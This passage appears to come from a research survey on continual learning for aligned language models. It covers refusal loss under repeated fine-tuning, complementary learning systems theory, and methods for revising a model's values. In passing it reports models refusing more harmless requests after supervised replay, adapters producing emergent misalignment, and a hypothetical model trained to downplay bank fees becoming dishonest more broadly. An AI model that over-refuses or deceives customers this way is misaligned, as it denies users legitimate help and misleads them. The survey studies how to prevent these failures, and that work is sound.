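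The researchers also removed each updated model's own refusal direction from its activity. This eliminated 71 percent of Llama's refusals after output matching, about the same share as in the starting model, but only 6 percent after supervised replay. Llama had apparently learned from supervised replay to refuse without relying on this direction. These refusals might depend on another direction or another layer, since the researchers examined only one layer in each model.

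*RefusalGuard* (2026), which presents a fine-tuning method designed to preserve the internal geometry of refusal, offers some contrary evidence. When the training data were harmful, several models fine-tuned with ordinary adapters had attack success rates above 70 percent. RefusalGuard kept them considerably safer, with some loss of task performance. Both results can be right, because preserving the geometry helps preserve the starting model's behaviour, which is useful if that model refuses well. But developers still have to test behaviour, since an update can improve safety while changing the refusal direction, or preserve the direction in a model that was already unsafe.

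### Other sequences of updates

Models may lose safety skills more easily than other skills. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B on pairs of tasks in both orders. One task in each pair tested a capability, such as science or common sense, and the other tested whether the model could recognize toxic statements, avoid social stereotypes, or respond well to criticism of an offensive remark. Each multiple-choice or yes-or-no task had about 2,240 examples.

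Across the nine pairs, the model lost an average of 17.9 points on the safety task when that task came first, but only 3.8 points on the capability task when the order was reversed. Part of the gap may be because the model had fewer points to lose on the capability tasks. On one common-sense task, for example, it scored only about 60 percent on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50.

The losses varied greatly from pair to pair, and the answer format may explain why. The table shows how many points the model lost on two of the safety tasks.

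| Safety task learned first | Then science (choose a letter) | Then common sense (choose a letter) | Then common sense (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes (choose a letter) | 43.5 | 46.9 | 13.5 |
| Toxic statements (toxic or not) | 6.9 | 4.0 | 38.1 |

The largest losses occurred when both tasks used the same answer format. The overlap account predicts this because the tasks share a format but need different rules for choosing an answer. The stereotype test often requires the model to say that it cannot tell, whereas the science questions always have a definite answer.

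Ung and colleagues also found that the average loss can hide larger losses for particular groups. After training on common-sense questions, the model's ability to recognize toxic statements declined most for statements about Muslims. In the worst case, one group's loss was about 10 points greater than the average. Retraining on 5 percent of the original safety data nearly restored overall performance.

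They related the losses to the shape of the loss landscape. Once a model has learned a task well, a later change Δ in its weights raises the old loss by roughly

½ × ΔᵀHΔ

where H describes how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. In a wide valley, the weights can move some distance without much harm, while in a narrow one a small movement is costly. Two of the three safety tasks ended in much sharper valleys than the capability tasks did, and across the six tasks sharpness accounted for 85 percent of the variation in average forgetting. With so few tasks, this is suggestive but not strong evidence.

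In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied longer sequences of updates. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law, code, finance and general science in turn, and combined refusal, truthfulness and lack of social bias into one safety score. Without a safeguard, the score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 after three updates and 24.9 after five. The first three updates lowered it by 13.1, 16.8 and 17.9 points, which looks more like compounding than the average pattern for Mistral and Llama described above does.

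Their own method estimates which directions in the adapter's weights matter most for safety and removes most of the new gradient along them. It also penalizes changes in the model's answers to safety examples. After each update it tests the model on 200 harmful requests, and if the result is more than 5 percent below the original level, the model rehearses safety examples for 200 steps. The score was 85.2 after three updates and 81.6 after five. Projecting the gradients contributed most, giving 82.4 after three updates without the other two parts. EWC reached only 52.1.

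Order had almost no effect in this experiment, unlike in the Mistral and Llama experiments. The unprotected model's final score was between 40.5 and 44.9 across all six orders of the first three tasks. The tasks may have been more alike, since none involved another language. The score also averages refusal with two other measures, which could hide differences in refusal.

Simply mixing 10 percent safety data into each update worked much less well here, scoring 64.8 after three updates and 50.9 after five. Supervised replay, with a similar share of about 9 percent, had nearly eliminated harmful answers from Mistral and Llama. The source of the safety examples could explain the difference, because Guo, Wu and Yiu used BeaverTails, the collection that made models less safe in the maths experiments of *DataRx*.

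The exact scores in *SafeAnchor* warrant caution because they are inconsistent. The paper reports that rehearsal starts when the score falls below 86.8, and that every run that fell below this threshold recovered to well above it. The average after the third update should therefore be above 86.8, but the reported average is 85.2.

Another approach, which requires no safety data, is to select which new examples to train on. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* trained three models on general instructions, maths, medicine and reading comprehension in turn. It kept only a fifth of the examples in each batch, choosing those with moderate gradients. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the four stages.

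| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Penalty on KL divergence from the aligned model | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Separate directions for each task (O-LoRA) | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| A random fifth of the examples | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| The fifth with moderate gradients | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| The fifth with the smallest gradients | 8.4 | 13.3 | 3.0 |

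Training on less data explains part of the benefit. For Qwen2.5-7B, random selection gave about 21 percent of the improvement that choosing moderate gradients did, and for the other two models it gave nearly half. Choosing the smallest gradients was safest but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with moderate ones. The examples with the largest gradients tended to have very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens, so the method mostly removed examples whose format differed from the model's usual style. EWC was again unreliable, halving the rate for one model and barely helping another. O-LoRA did well here but gained only about five points over no safeguard in *SafeAnchor*, so its value is uncertain too.

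Removing a smaller share of the data can still leave a model much less safe after fine-tuning. *DataShield* (2026) filtered out the 20 percent of Dolly examples that its method rated most dangerous. After Llama-3 trained on the rest, attacks in one test succeeded 60.0 percent of the time, up from 12.75 percent before fine-tuning.

### How far the results extend

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used Google's Gemma-2-9B, the largest model in any of these sequences, as a check. Its attack success rate was 2.1 percent at the start. After three updates, the rate averaged 8.5 percent without replay and 2.1 percent with both replay signals. In the one order where they tried all four conditions, supervised replay again lowered harmful compliance and raised over-refusal, while output matching kept the model closer to its starting point.

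Evidence on larger models comes from single updates. Wang, Zhang and colleagues extended their tests of risk scores to Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, and *RefusalGuard* found that harmful fine-tuning damaged a 14-billion-weight Qwen model as severely as smaller ones. Size alone therefore does not seem to protect much against harmful data. These studies do not show how a leading commercial model would respond to a series of harmless updates, with or without replay.

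Five updates are also few compared with the number a widely used model goes through. Over a longer series, a fixed buffer might become less effective as the model changes, or supervised replay might keep adding to over-refusal. Most of the experiments used low-rank adapters and supervised fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about long rounds of reinforcement learning. According to van de Ven and colleagues, companies tend to retrain whole networks from scratch on all their data instead of relying on continual learning, although retraining is expensive.

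Refusal is still the main measure of safety in this research. Automated judges usually decide whether a model has complied, and most tests use fixed lists of direct requests, so they cannot measure how a model would respond to an attacker who adapts. The sequence of four tasks included a test of truthfulness, on which Qwen2.5-7B averaged 38.2 percent without a safeguard and 50.2 percent when it trained only on the examples with the smallest gradients. This suggests that protecting refusals can also help protect truthfulness, but a test of factual questions does not test whether a model would lie to a customer. A buffer of refusals contains no examples of honesty under pressure, so a developer who also wants to preserve that honesty would need to rehearse and test it separately.

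## Fast and slow learning systems

Most safeguards tested so far put new material directly into the weights that hold the old material, then try to limit the damage. Another approach is to keep new material out of those weights at first. Complementary learning systems theory, which McClelland and colleagues proposed in 1995, holds that mammalian brains work this way. The hippocampus stores new experience quickly, and the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain that supports perception, language and general knowledge, absorbs it slowly.

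### How the two systems divide the work

Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, give the example of an animal that narrowly escapes a lion at a watering hole. The animal should learn from this one encounter to avoid the place. A single large change to its cortical connections might achieve that, but could also disrupt its knowledge of less dangerous animals.

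In the theory, the encounter produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex, and nerve pathways carry a compressed version of it to the hippocampus. There, a small set of neurons represents that combination of place, animal and events, and the connections among these neurons quickly strengthen. When the animal sees the watering hole again, part of the hippocampal pattern becomes active and the strengthened connections restore the rest. Return pathways then reinstate the original pattern in the neocortex. Each reinstatement slightly changes the cortical connections, until the neocortex can produce the pattern without the hippocampus.

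The hippocampus can learn quickly with little interference because its patterns are sparse, with few neurons active at once. Suppose each memory activates a random 2 percent of 10,000 units. Two memories then share only 4 of their 200 active units on average. If each memory activated half the units, two memories would share an average of 2,500 of their 5,000. Recordings from rats support this part of the theory. Neurons in the hippocampus fire in far more specific places than those in the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway to the hippocampus, and fewer of them fire at once.

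Sparse patterns, like French's sharpened patterns, are a poor basis for generalization because they hardly overlap. The theory therefore also needs the neocortex, whose overlapping patterns capture what many experiences have in common.

### Memory after damage to the hippocampus

In 1957 Scoville and Milner described a patient, known as HM, who had had large parts of the hippocampus removed on both sides of his brain. He could form almost no new memories of events and had also lost memories from the period before the operation. His intellect and older memories seemed intact. People with this kind of amnesia can still learn skills through practice, such as tracing a figure seen in a mirror, and they slowly learn facts they encounter often. One would expect this if the neocortex learns a little from every experience.

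The theory relies most heavily on the finding that recent memories suffer more than old ones after hippocampal damage. A simpler explanation would be that the brain makes two copies of each memory from the start, and the hippocampal copy fades faster. If that were so, an animal without a hippocampus would have only a fading cortical copy, so it should never remember older events better than recent ones.

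Three animal experiments contradict this. In one (Kim and Fanselow, 1992), rats received 15 pairings of a tone with an electric shock in an unfamiliar chamber. The researchers damaged the hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later and returned the rats to the chamber after a week's recovery. Rats that had surgery after one day showed hardly any fear of the chamber. Fear increased with the delay before surgery, so something outside the hippocampus must have grown stronger during that time.

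The human evidence is harder to interpret. In one study, patients who had received electroconvulsive treatment for depression had trouble recalling recent television shows, but depression may have kept them from learning much about the shows.

McClelland and colleagues summarized consolidation, the process by which memories become independent of the hippocampus, in two equations. The hippocampal trace H fades at a rate D, and the cortical trace S grows in proportion to it:

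H(t) = H(0) × e^(−Dt)

change in S per day = C × H(t) × (1 − S) − cortical forgetting

Here C is the rate of consolidation. If the neocortex forgets nothing, the second equation gives a final strength of

S(final) = 1 − [1 − S(0)] × e^(−C × H(0) / D)

The final strength of the memory in the cortex depends on the ratio of C, the rate of transfer, to D, the rate at which the hippocampal trace fades. The values that McClelland and colleagues fitted to the shock experiment (C = 0.04, D = 0.05, H(0) = 0.8 and S(0) = 0.03) give a final strength of 49 percent of the maximum. Halving the rate of fading would raise it to 73 percent, even if the cortex learned no faster. A slow-learning system therefore needs a fast-learning one that retains memories long enough to transfer them. In the fitted models, the hippocampal trace lost half its strength in about two weeks for the shocked rats, and in nearly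 two years for the people tested on television shows.

### Replay during sleep

The hippocampus also reactivates recent experience during rest and sleep. Without this, consolidation would take very long because it would depend on events happening again. In 1994 Wilson and McNaughton recorded from 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at a time in rats. Neurons that had fired together while a rat explored a place tended to fire together again when it later rested or slept somewhere else. They had not done so during sleep before the exploration.

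McClelland and colleagues acknowledged in 1995 that there was little direct evidence that this activity reinstated patterns in the neocortex. By 2016, Kumaran and colleagues could cite recordings of coordinated replay in the hippocampus and several cortical regions. Replay runs about twenty times faster than the original experience, which allows many repetitions in one period of sleep. Other researchers had found that disrupting the brief bursts of activity in which replay occurs impaired rats' memory. This is better evidence than recordings alone that replay contributes to memory, although the disruption may have affected more than replay.

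The theory requires the brain to mix old memories with the new one to prevent interference, but it is less clear which old memories it uses. Kumaran and colleagues consider three possibilities. The hippocampus might replay whatever recent experiences it still holds, or mainly those related to the new one. Or the neocortex might generate activity that fits its existing knowledge without reproducing any particular event, which would be a natural form of pseudorehearsal.

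### Why the cortex learns in small steps

McClelland and colleagues give two reasons for a low learning rate. The first is statistical. Each experience is one sample from an environment, and a learner that keeps only its weights has to estimate what the environment is like from a stream of such samples. A simple rule for doing this is

new estimate = old estimate + ε × (observation − old estimate)

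Suppose 90 percent of dogs are friendly and a child correctly estimates the proportion at 0.9. The child then meets an aggressive dog, which counts as 0. The estimate falls to 0.45 with a learning rate ε of 0.5, but only to 0.891 with ε at 0.01. In the long run, the estimate typically misses the true value by about 0.17 at the higher rate and 0.02 at the lower one. The lower rate averages over many more dogs, but the estimate then takes 69 encounters to move halfway to a new value.

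The second reason is that the best change to one weight in a layered network depends on all the other weights. The gradient gives the right direction for each weight only while the rest stay roughly where they are. If all the weights change a lot at once, the changes can undermine one another.

Neither reason implies that slow learning alone protects old knowledge. In the ape example, many small steps only on gorillas would lead to the same weights as one large step, because every step points in the same direction. Small steps help because they allow steps on chimpanzees in between. A developer who merely lowers the learning rate and trains for longer on new data omits the interleaving that slow learning needs to work.

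### Replay weighted by goals

The main addition in the 2016 update is Kumaran and colleagues' proposal that the hippocampus replays surprising, rewarding or dangerous experiences more often than their frequency would warrant. A cortex that learned from a faithful record of experience would give little weight to rare events, however important. As evidence for the proposal, they cite recordings from rats in which replay favoured places where the animals had found rewards.

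If one dog in a hundred is aggressive but aggressive dogs make up a fifth of the events from which the cortex learns, the rule's estimate of the proportion of friendly dogs settles near 0.8 instead of 0.99. The child becomes suitably wary but overestimates how common aggressive dogs are. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that post-traumatic stress disorder could be an extreme case, in which repeated reactivation lets one terrible experience dominate.

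Developers updating aligned language models face a similar choice. Rehearsing dangerous requests more often than they occur in ordinary use helps preserve refusals, but it can also distort a model's behaviour. Mistral, for example, refused more harmless requests after supervised replay.

### Remote memories and fast cortical learning

McClelland and colleagues argued in 1995 that if some memories needed the hippocampus permanently, damage to it should affect memories of every age. Two years later, Nadel and Moscovitch proposed multiple trace theory, which avoids this prediction. In this theory, detailed memories of personal experiences always depend on the hippocampus. Each time someone recalls an event, the hippocampus stores another trace of it, so older memories have more traces and are more likely to survive partial damage. Recent memories would then be the most vulnerable, even though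 the older ones had never moved out of the hippocampus.

The two theories differ most clearly on what happens after the hippocampus is completely destroyed. Multiple trace theory predicts that even vivid childhood memories will lose their detail. Complementary learning systems theory is compatible with some of this loss, because features that many experiences share transfer easily to the neocortex, while the peculiar details of one afternoon may fade before they transfer. Its argument for slow, interleaved learning concerns general knowledge, and would hold even if some personal memories always depended on the hippocampus.

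The second objection is that the neocortex sometimes learns quickly, as it did when the rats learned two new food locations in a familiar arena. In a follow-up experiment, genes associated with changes in neural connections were more active in the neocortex 80 minutes after rats learned new pairs in a familiar arena than after they did so in an unfamiliar one.

Kumaran and colleagues responded by amending the theory. They no longer describe the neocortex as inherently slow, because its speed depends on what it has already learned, and they now say slow interleaving is needed only for information that conflicts with existing knowledge. This argument would be circular if fast learning were the only evidence that information fits what the cortex has learned. The analysis of linear networks avoids this problem because it can use what a network has already learned to predict which parts of a lesson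 the network will learn quickly.

A further challenge is that the hippocampus itself seems to support some generalization. People who have seen A paired with B and B with C can quickly infer a link between A and C, and this ability involves the hippocampus. Kumaran and colleagues reply that the hippocampus can still store the two pairs separately. Recalling the first pair brings B to mind, and feeding B back into the hippocampus recalls the second. Separately stored items can therefore produce a conclusion that none of them contains, which also matters for language models that look things up.

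### Networks with two speeds

Two years before McCloskey and Cohen's paper, Hinton and Plaut had already built a network that learned at two speeds. Each of its connections had a slow weight, which held lasting knowledge, and a fast weight, which changed quickly and then decayed towards zero. The effective strength of the connection was their sum:

w = w(slow) + w(fast)

They used it to recover old memories that later learning had blurred. If later learning has lowered a slow weight from 0.8 to 0.2, a fast weight of 0.6 restores the old total, and the connection returns to 0.2 as the fast weight decays. Rehearsing only a few of the old associations brought back the rest, because the fast weights temporarily cancelled changes that had affected all of them.

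French's 1997 "pseudo-recurrent" network had separate parts for fast and slow learning. An early-processing area learned new items, and a final-storage area held established knowledge. While the early-processing area trained on a new item, the final-storage area supplied it with pseudopatterns (the inputs and outputs used in pseudorehearsal), so it learned the new item together with an approximation of everything the system had already learned. It then passed the result to final storage, either by copying its weights or by generating pseudopatterns of its own. French found that the system forgot gradually instead of abruptly.

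Ans and Rousset published a similar pair of networks in the same year. The first network learned from the outside world while the second supplied pseudopatterns of past knowledge. The first then used pseudopatterns to update the second.

The early-processing area in these designs is a second network with overlapping patterns, unlike the hippocampus, which keeps a sparse record of separate events. It avoids interference only because it rehearses. French's weight-copying is close to what developers do when they train a copy of a model and release it after testing. Training the copy leaves the original unchanged, but the copy can still forget.

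Replay from a separate store has also worked in larger networks. Kumaran and colleagues point to the Deep Q-Network, which reached human-level scores across many Atari games in 2015. It learned from both stored experiences and the latest ones, and this was critical to its success.

### Keeping new information outside a language model's weights

A language model can use new information without training if the information is in its context, the text it processes before it answers. A company can write an instruction there, or a retrieval system can search a collection of documents and insert the relevant passages. A separate memory network can learn new material and feed its output to the main model, and an adapter can store a learned correction separately from the original weights.

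The table compares these options. The entries for adapters follow from the fact that one adapter's weights are shared by everything it has learned.

| Where the new information is | How it gets there | Removing one item | Interference between stored items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the context | Someone writes or edits text | Easy | Low |
| Searchable documents | Someone adds a document | Easy | Low |
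| Separate memory network | The network's weights change | Difficult | High |
| Adapter | Fine-tuning | Difficult, though removing the whole adapter is easy | High |

Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a continually learning system should combine such stores with occasional changes to the model's weights. The proposed system has a core model, a working memory for the current task, and a long-term memory that lasts between tasks. While in use, it records experience in long-term memory and retrieves what it needs. It waits until enough experience has built up, then uses a quiet period to replay the stored material and train the core model on what is generally useful. It can then compress or delete some of the records.

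They also explain why neither half would be enough alone. Long contexts take a lot of computation to process, and models reason less well as the context grows. The results of searching a collection are sensitive to how a question is worded. Repeated training causes forgetting, and adapters do not solve this because merging several of them into one model remains difficult.

This proposal is untested. Dorovatas and colleagues say that infrequent consolidation naturally reduces forgetting, but how often consolidation happens matters less than what data it mixes. Ten customers' datasets can change the weights as much in one annual session as in ten separate ones, but in a single session the developer can mix all ten with older material, so that no single dataset comes last in training.

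### Training prompts and weights together

Tiwari and colleagues tested a simpler combination in *Learning, Fast and Slow*. The model's own weights were the slow part, and a set of four or eight written prompts was the fast part. Training alternated between the two:

1. The current model tries problems with different prompts. A second language model reads the attempts, diagnoses the mistakes and proposes edits to the prompts.
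2. The method keeps a varied set of prompts, each of which does well on different problems.
3. For the next six training steps, the model answers each problem under every prompt in the set, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights towards the better answers.

They compared this with reinforcement learning alone on three tasks, mostly using Qwen3-8B. The tasks were predicting the output of code, solving maths problems, and finding the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. The table shows how many times fewer training steps the combined method needed to match the best score of reinforcement learning, and the accuracy that each method's learning curve was approaching.

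| Task | Reduction in steps | Reinforcement learning alone (%) | Prompts and weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code output | 3.0 times | 43.0 | 47.4 |
| Maths | 1.4 times | 46.4 | 49.2 |
| Claim checking | 3.0 times | 17.3 | 25.0 |

At the same level of performance, the combined method also kept the model closer to its starting point, with a KL divergence up to 70 percent lower. A model trained this way on physics later reached 24.2 percent on claim checking, compared with 19.9 percent after reinforcement learning alone.

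The most relevant experiment doesn't show that less movement reduces forgetting. Tiwari and colleagues trained models on claim checking, code and physics in turn, for 200 steps each. At the end, every method scored 44 to 46 percent on the first task. They differed on the second, where reinforcement learning alone reached 20.4 percent and the combined method reached 40.6 percent. Adding replay of earlier tasks gave 19.1 percent, and adding a penalty on KL divergence gave 20.2 percent. The fast store therefore helped the model keep learning, while replay did not. All these tests measured skills, so they do not show whether refusals would survive.

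The results also show that a fast store and the weights can come to depend on each other. On code, the trained model scored 43.1 percent with the prompts used in its training and 25.1 percent without them, well below the 38.1 percent from reinforcement learning alone. Deleting the prompts would not have restored the original model, because the weights had changed too. For a change to be fully reversible, the slow weights must stay fixed while the fast store is being tested.

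Moving the contents of a prompt into the weights only partly worked. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model to give the same answers without the prompt as it gave with it. The trained model did better than the original model with the prompt, but its performance levelled off well below that of the combined method.

### A staged update for an aligned model

These findings suggest that a developer can update an aligned model by leaving the released weights unchanged and putting each change in a store that is easy to remove, preferably as readable text. The developer then tests the model with and without the change, for harmful compliance, over-refusal and honesty as well as the new skill, and removes any change that causes problems. Many of the remaining changes never need to enter the weights. A company's price list, for example, works well as a document.

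If a change does need to become permanent, the developer trains a copy of the model on it together with alignment material. One possible loss function is

L = KL(new model ‖ released model with the store), averaged over ordinary requests
  + β × KL(new model ‖ released model without the store), averaged over alignment requests

The first term transfers the change to the copy, and the second keeps the copy's behavior close to the released model's on requests where behavior should stay the same. The alignment requests should over-represent rare dangers, as in goal-weighted replay, and include harmless requests that look dangerous. The developer keeps the store and the old weights until the new copy has passed the tests without the store. As with output matching, the copy would also inherit the released model's faults.

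The separate parts of this procedure have some experimental support, but none of the studies of fast and slow learning described here tested the whole procedure on an aligned model. Two objections show where it could fail.

A fast store can change a model's conduct as much as training can. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, the optimized maths prompt included an instruction to say when a problem could not be solved because information was missing, while the optimized physics prompt included an instruction to choose the most plausible option anyway. The physics instruction was sensible for a multiple-choice test, but as a general rule it would encourage guessing. Adapters can do more harm, since even very small ones have produced emergent misalignment.

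A change to a store is easier to find and undo than a change to weights. A reviewer can read the line about guessing in the physics prompt, but could not find it in a matrix of weights. Removing the line only affects future answers, and cannot take back advice the model has already given or an email it has sent. Testing is also hard because entries can interact, much as separate memories can support an inference that neither contains. Twenty entries make 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations. Developers therefore need to test the entries that are likely to be retrieved together, and to keep monitoring the system in use.

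The second objection is that consolidation brings interference back, because it trains the same weights further. Staging cannot remove this risk, but it gives the developer time to reject bad changes, combine the rest and choose suitable alignment examples. The developer can do none of this when each customer's data go straight into the weights. The experiments on rehearsal give good reason to expect the alignment examples to help, at least with refusals.

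A change may also generalize differently once it is in the weights. If the bank that wanted a model to play down the fees on one account gave it a written instruction to do so, the model might obey but remain candid about everything else. Training the same behaviour into the weights could make the model dishonest about other products too. Tests passed with the instruction in the context would not rule this out, so the developer has to repeat them after consolidation, including on subjects the instruction never mentioned.

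## Updates that are meant to change a model's values

Most of the safeguards described so far treat any change in a model's earlier behavior as damage, but some updates are meant to change that behavior. A developer may decide that a rule was too strict, or a new law may require a rule that did not exist when annotators rated the training examples. The usual methods of training on human preferences fix the standard when people give their ratings, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that this standard does not update by itself once the model is in use. The developer then has to overwrite one part of the alignment training and preserve the rest.

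### Adding, revising and withdrawing a rule

Suppose a developer wants a model to refer people who ask about medicine doses to a doctor or pharmacist. If the model has no settled way of answering these questions, the update adds a value. It should change only the answers about doses, so rehearsing the old alignment examples is the right safeguard.

A year later, the developer revises the rule. The model should now give the standard dose and refer only people with a warning sign, such as liver disease. Someone who asks how much paracetamol an adult can take should get the figure printed on the packet, and the update has failed if the model still gives its old answer.

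Later still, the developer withdraws the rule and relies on the model's general honesty and care to guide its answers about doses. This change is harder to train because no single answer replaces the old one. A referral will sometimes still be best, and training the model never to give one would be a new rule.

Revising a model's values has the same form as the AB-AC task, in which each syllable is paired with one word in the first list and a different word in the second. The dose question is A, the old answer (a referral) is B, and the new answer (the printed dose) is C. McCloskey and Cohen counted the loss of B as a failure, but here the developer intends it. The developer still has to stop the loss from spreading to similar requests that should get their old answers, such as a question about how much paracetamol would kill someone.

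### When the old answer survives behind a cue

McCloskey and Cohen's network failed to use its context units to keep the two lists apart. A language model is far better at using context, which creates a risk when an update is meant to change its values. The model may give the new answer only to requests that resemble the new training data and keep giving the old answer to everything else.

The earlier network that learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1, 1) can illustrate this. Let the middle unit represent a question about a dose, the first unit a casual style of asking, found in the old data, and the third unit a formal style, found in the new data. An output of 1 means "refer" and −1 means "give the dose".

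| Training | Weights | Casual question | Formal question | Neither style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, then new rule | (0.5, −0.25, −0.75) | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Old and new rules interleaved | (1, 0, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Old rule, then new rule in both styles | (−0.33, −0.67, −0.33) | −1 | −1 | −0.67 |

Interleaving protected the old lesson when both lessons were worth keeping. Here it reduces the weight from the dose question to zero, so the answer depends only on the style of the request. A test with only formal questions would show complete success in all three rows.

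A complete reversal may be especially likely to leave the old answer in place. In the plant experiment, networks that had to learn the opposite rule represented it separately and kept the first rule. A language model could likewise keep both answers and switch between them based on the wording of a request, its language, or the instructions that precede it. A developer can reduce the risk by training the new answer on both original and new requests, and by testing the model on both. If a model needs both answers, for example because a hospital wants to keep the old rule, the developer should choose an explicit cue for switching between them and train the model to follow it.

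### How rehearsal opposes the update

A rehearsal buffer that predates the revision pairs dose questions with referrals. Suppose the model trains on 900 dose questions with the new answer and 100 with the old one, and nothing distinguishes the two sets. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, so the model learns to refer 10 percent of the people who ask. If something does distinguish the sets, the model can learn to use it as a cue for which answer to give.

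Stored outputs cause the same problem. Output matching preserves the old model's faults, which now include the old rule. Pseudorehearsal also preserves that rule if the old model writes new answers to dose questions. Gradient projection would remove the revision itself, because the revision conflicts with the old examples. Repairing the model afterwards with a few stored referrals could also undo the update, since lost refusals can return after very little retraining.

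Outdated tests are just as misleading. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2023), in *COPR*, measure backward transfer, which is the average change in a model's score on each earlier task since it learned that task:

backward transfer = average of (current score − score just after learning the task)

If a test counts referrals as correct and an update reduces the share of people the model refers from 95 percent to 5 percent, the score falls by 90 points. A system that automatically rehearses old examples whenever a score falls would then train the model to follow the old rule again.

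### Methods for learning preferences in sequence

COPR, short for Continual Optimal Policy Regularization, trains a model on one set of human preferences after another. For each request, annotators rank several responses, and the method calculates a target probability for each one:

target probability ∝ previous model's probability × e^(reward / β)

Here β controls how far a reward can move the model. Suppose the previous model chooses between a referral and the printed dose with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and annotators now prefer the dose. COPR gives the referral a reward of −0.5 and the dose a reward of 0.5. With β at 1, the target probability for the dose is 0.40, so the model would still usually refer people. With β at 0.5, the target rises to 0.65. A high β, chosen for caution, can therefore leave an intended revision incomplete.

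COPR also stores examples from earlier tasks and limits how far the model can move from the targets for those examples. *COPR* (2024), a later version of the paper, tested the method on Llama-7B with three tasks in sequence: answering questions helpfully and harmlessly, summarizing Reddit posts, and continuing film reviews in a positive tone. Automatic judges scored the responses from 0 to 1. The paper compared COPR with methods including direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

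| Training | Average final score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on each task in turn | 0.720 | 0.043 |
| DPO with 5 percent replay | 0.758 | 0.024 |
| COPR with 5 percent replay | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| Retraining on old and new data together | 0.786 | – |

COPR performed almost as well as full retraining, though it forgot slightly more than DPO with replay. Removing the limits on movement away from the old targets lowered its average score to 0.700. Increasing the replayed share from 1 to 10 percent raised the score only from 0.764 to 0.784.

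Continual Proximal Policy Optimization (CPPO; Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024) is more selective about what it preserves. It gives each response one weight for learning and another for retention. Both weights rise for a response that the model often gives and that scores well. If a frequent response scores badly, the learning weight rises and the retention weight falls. That would suit a revision, because the method would stop protecting referrals once they scored badly.

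The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model to summarize posts from a relationship forum and then posts on 28 other subjects. A separate model rated the quality of the summaries. Over both sets, the model trained with CPPO scored 3.21, compared with 2.50 for one trained on the two sets in turn with ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.67 for one retrained on both together. The CPPO model's summaries of the relationship posts improved during the second task. When the researchers gave every response the same retention weight, the model forgot some of the first task and learned the second less well.

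Neither experiment tested revision, because none of the later tasks called for an answer that earlier training had taught the model to avoid. CPPO also assumes that scores for the old tasks stay roughly the same, and the researchers protected the scoring model against forgetting earlier preferences. In the medicine example, that protection could cause the scoring model to keep rewarding referrals.

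Researchers have since recognized the problem. *LifeAlign* (2025) proposes a memory that condenses what a model has learned about preferences and suppresses conflicting signals. Chen, Sun and colleagues argue in *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, that alignment methods must reweight competing preferences instead of treating everything from the past as equally reusable. Reweighting is not enough for a deliberate revision, because the developer has to decide which old examples are now wrong.

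### Sorting the old examples

Before an update, the developer should sort the rehearsal examples into those that still hold, those that need a new answer and those to drop. *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called TRACE that automates much of this sorting. It starts with pairs of responses in which annotators preferred one to the other. A judge model then checks whether each response complies with the new policy.

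When the preferred response becomes wrong, the rejected one may still be wrong too. Under the old dose rule, annotators might have preferred a referral over an answer that recommended twice the safe amount. The revised rule calls for the printed dose, so neither response is acceptable. The table shows what TRACE does with each combination, and what a developer should do if some values have been withdrawn.

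| Old preferred response | Old rejected response | TRACE | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | Breaks the new policy | Keeps the preference | Keep |
| Breaks the new policy | Complies | Reverses the preference | Rewrite by reversing |
| Breaks the new policy | Breaks the new policy | Suppresses both, or adds a new answer | Rewrite with a new answer |
| Complies | Complies | Keeps the preference | Keep, or drop if it rests on a withdrawn value |

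The last row matters when a rule is withdrawn. Once the dose rule is gone, a referral and the printed dose may both be acceptable. TRACE would keep the pair because the old preferred response still complies, and this would preserve the model's tendency to refer people. The developer should drop that pair and any stored outputs for it.

After sorting the pairs, TRACE trains on the conflicting ones and penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the kept ones. It gives a conflicting pair more weight if its gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient for sample data that follows the new policy.

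Sen Sharma and colleagues tested TRACE on 30,000 requests under a known change of policy. The new policy kept the old rules on financial crime and copyright. It replaced a ban on personal attacks with an instruction to give sharp, even confrontational criticism when asked, and it extended the refusal of medical advice to any discussion of alternative medicine. Across three models with seven to nine billion weights, TRACE reached 70.2 percent agreement with the target policy, compared with 54.7 percent for U2A, which only suppresses unwanted responses.

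In a later version, Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of sorting. On a public set of safety preferences, Llama-3.1-8B followed the new policy in 70.7 percent of its responses with the full method and 58.1 percent without sorting. Removing the penalty on the kept examples raised this figure slightly, to 71.5 percent, but lowered the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 70.2 to 64.1. Preserving behavior that still applied was therefore worthwhile even when the aim was to change the model.

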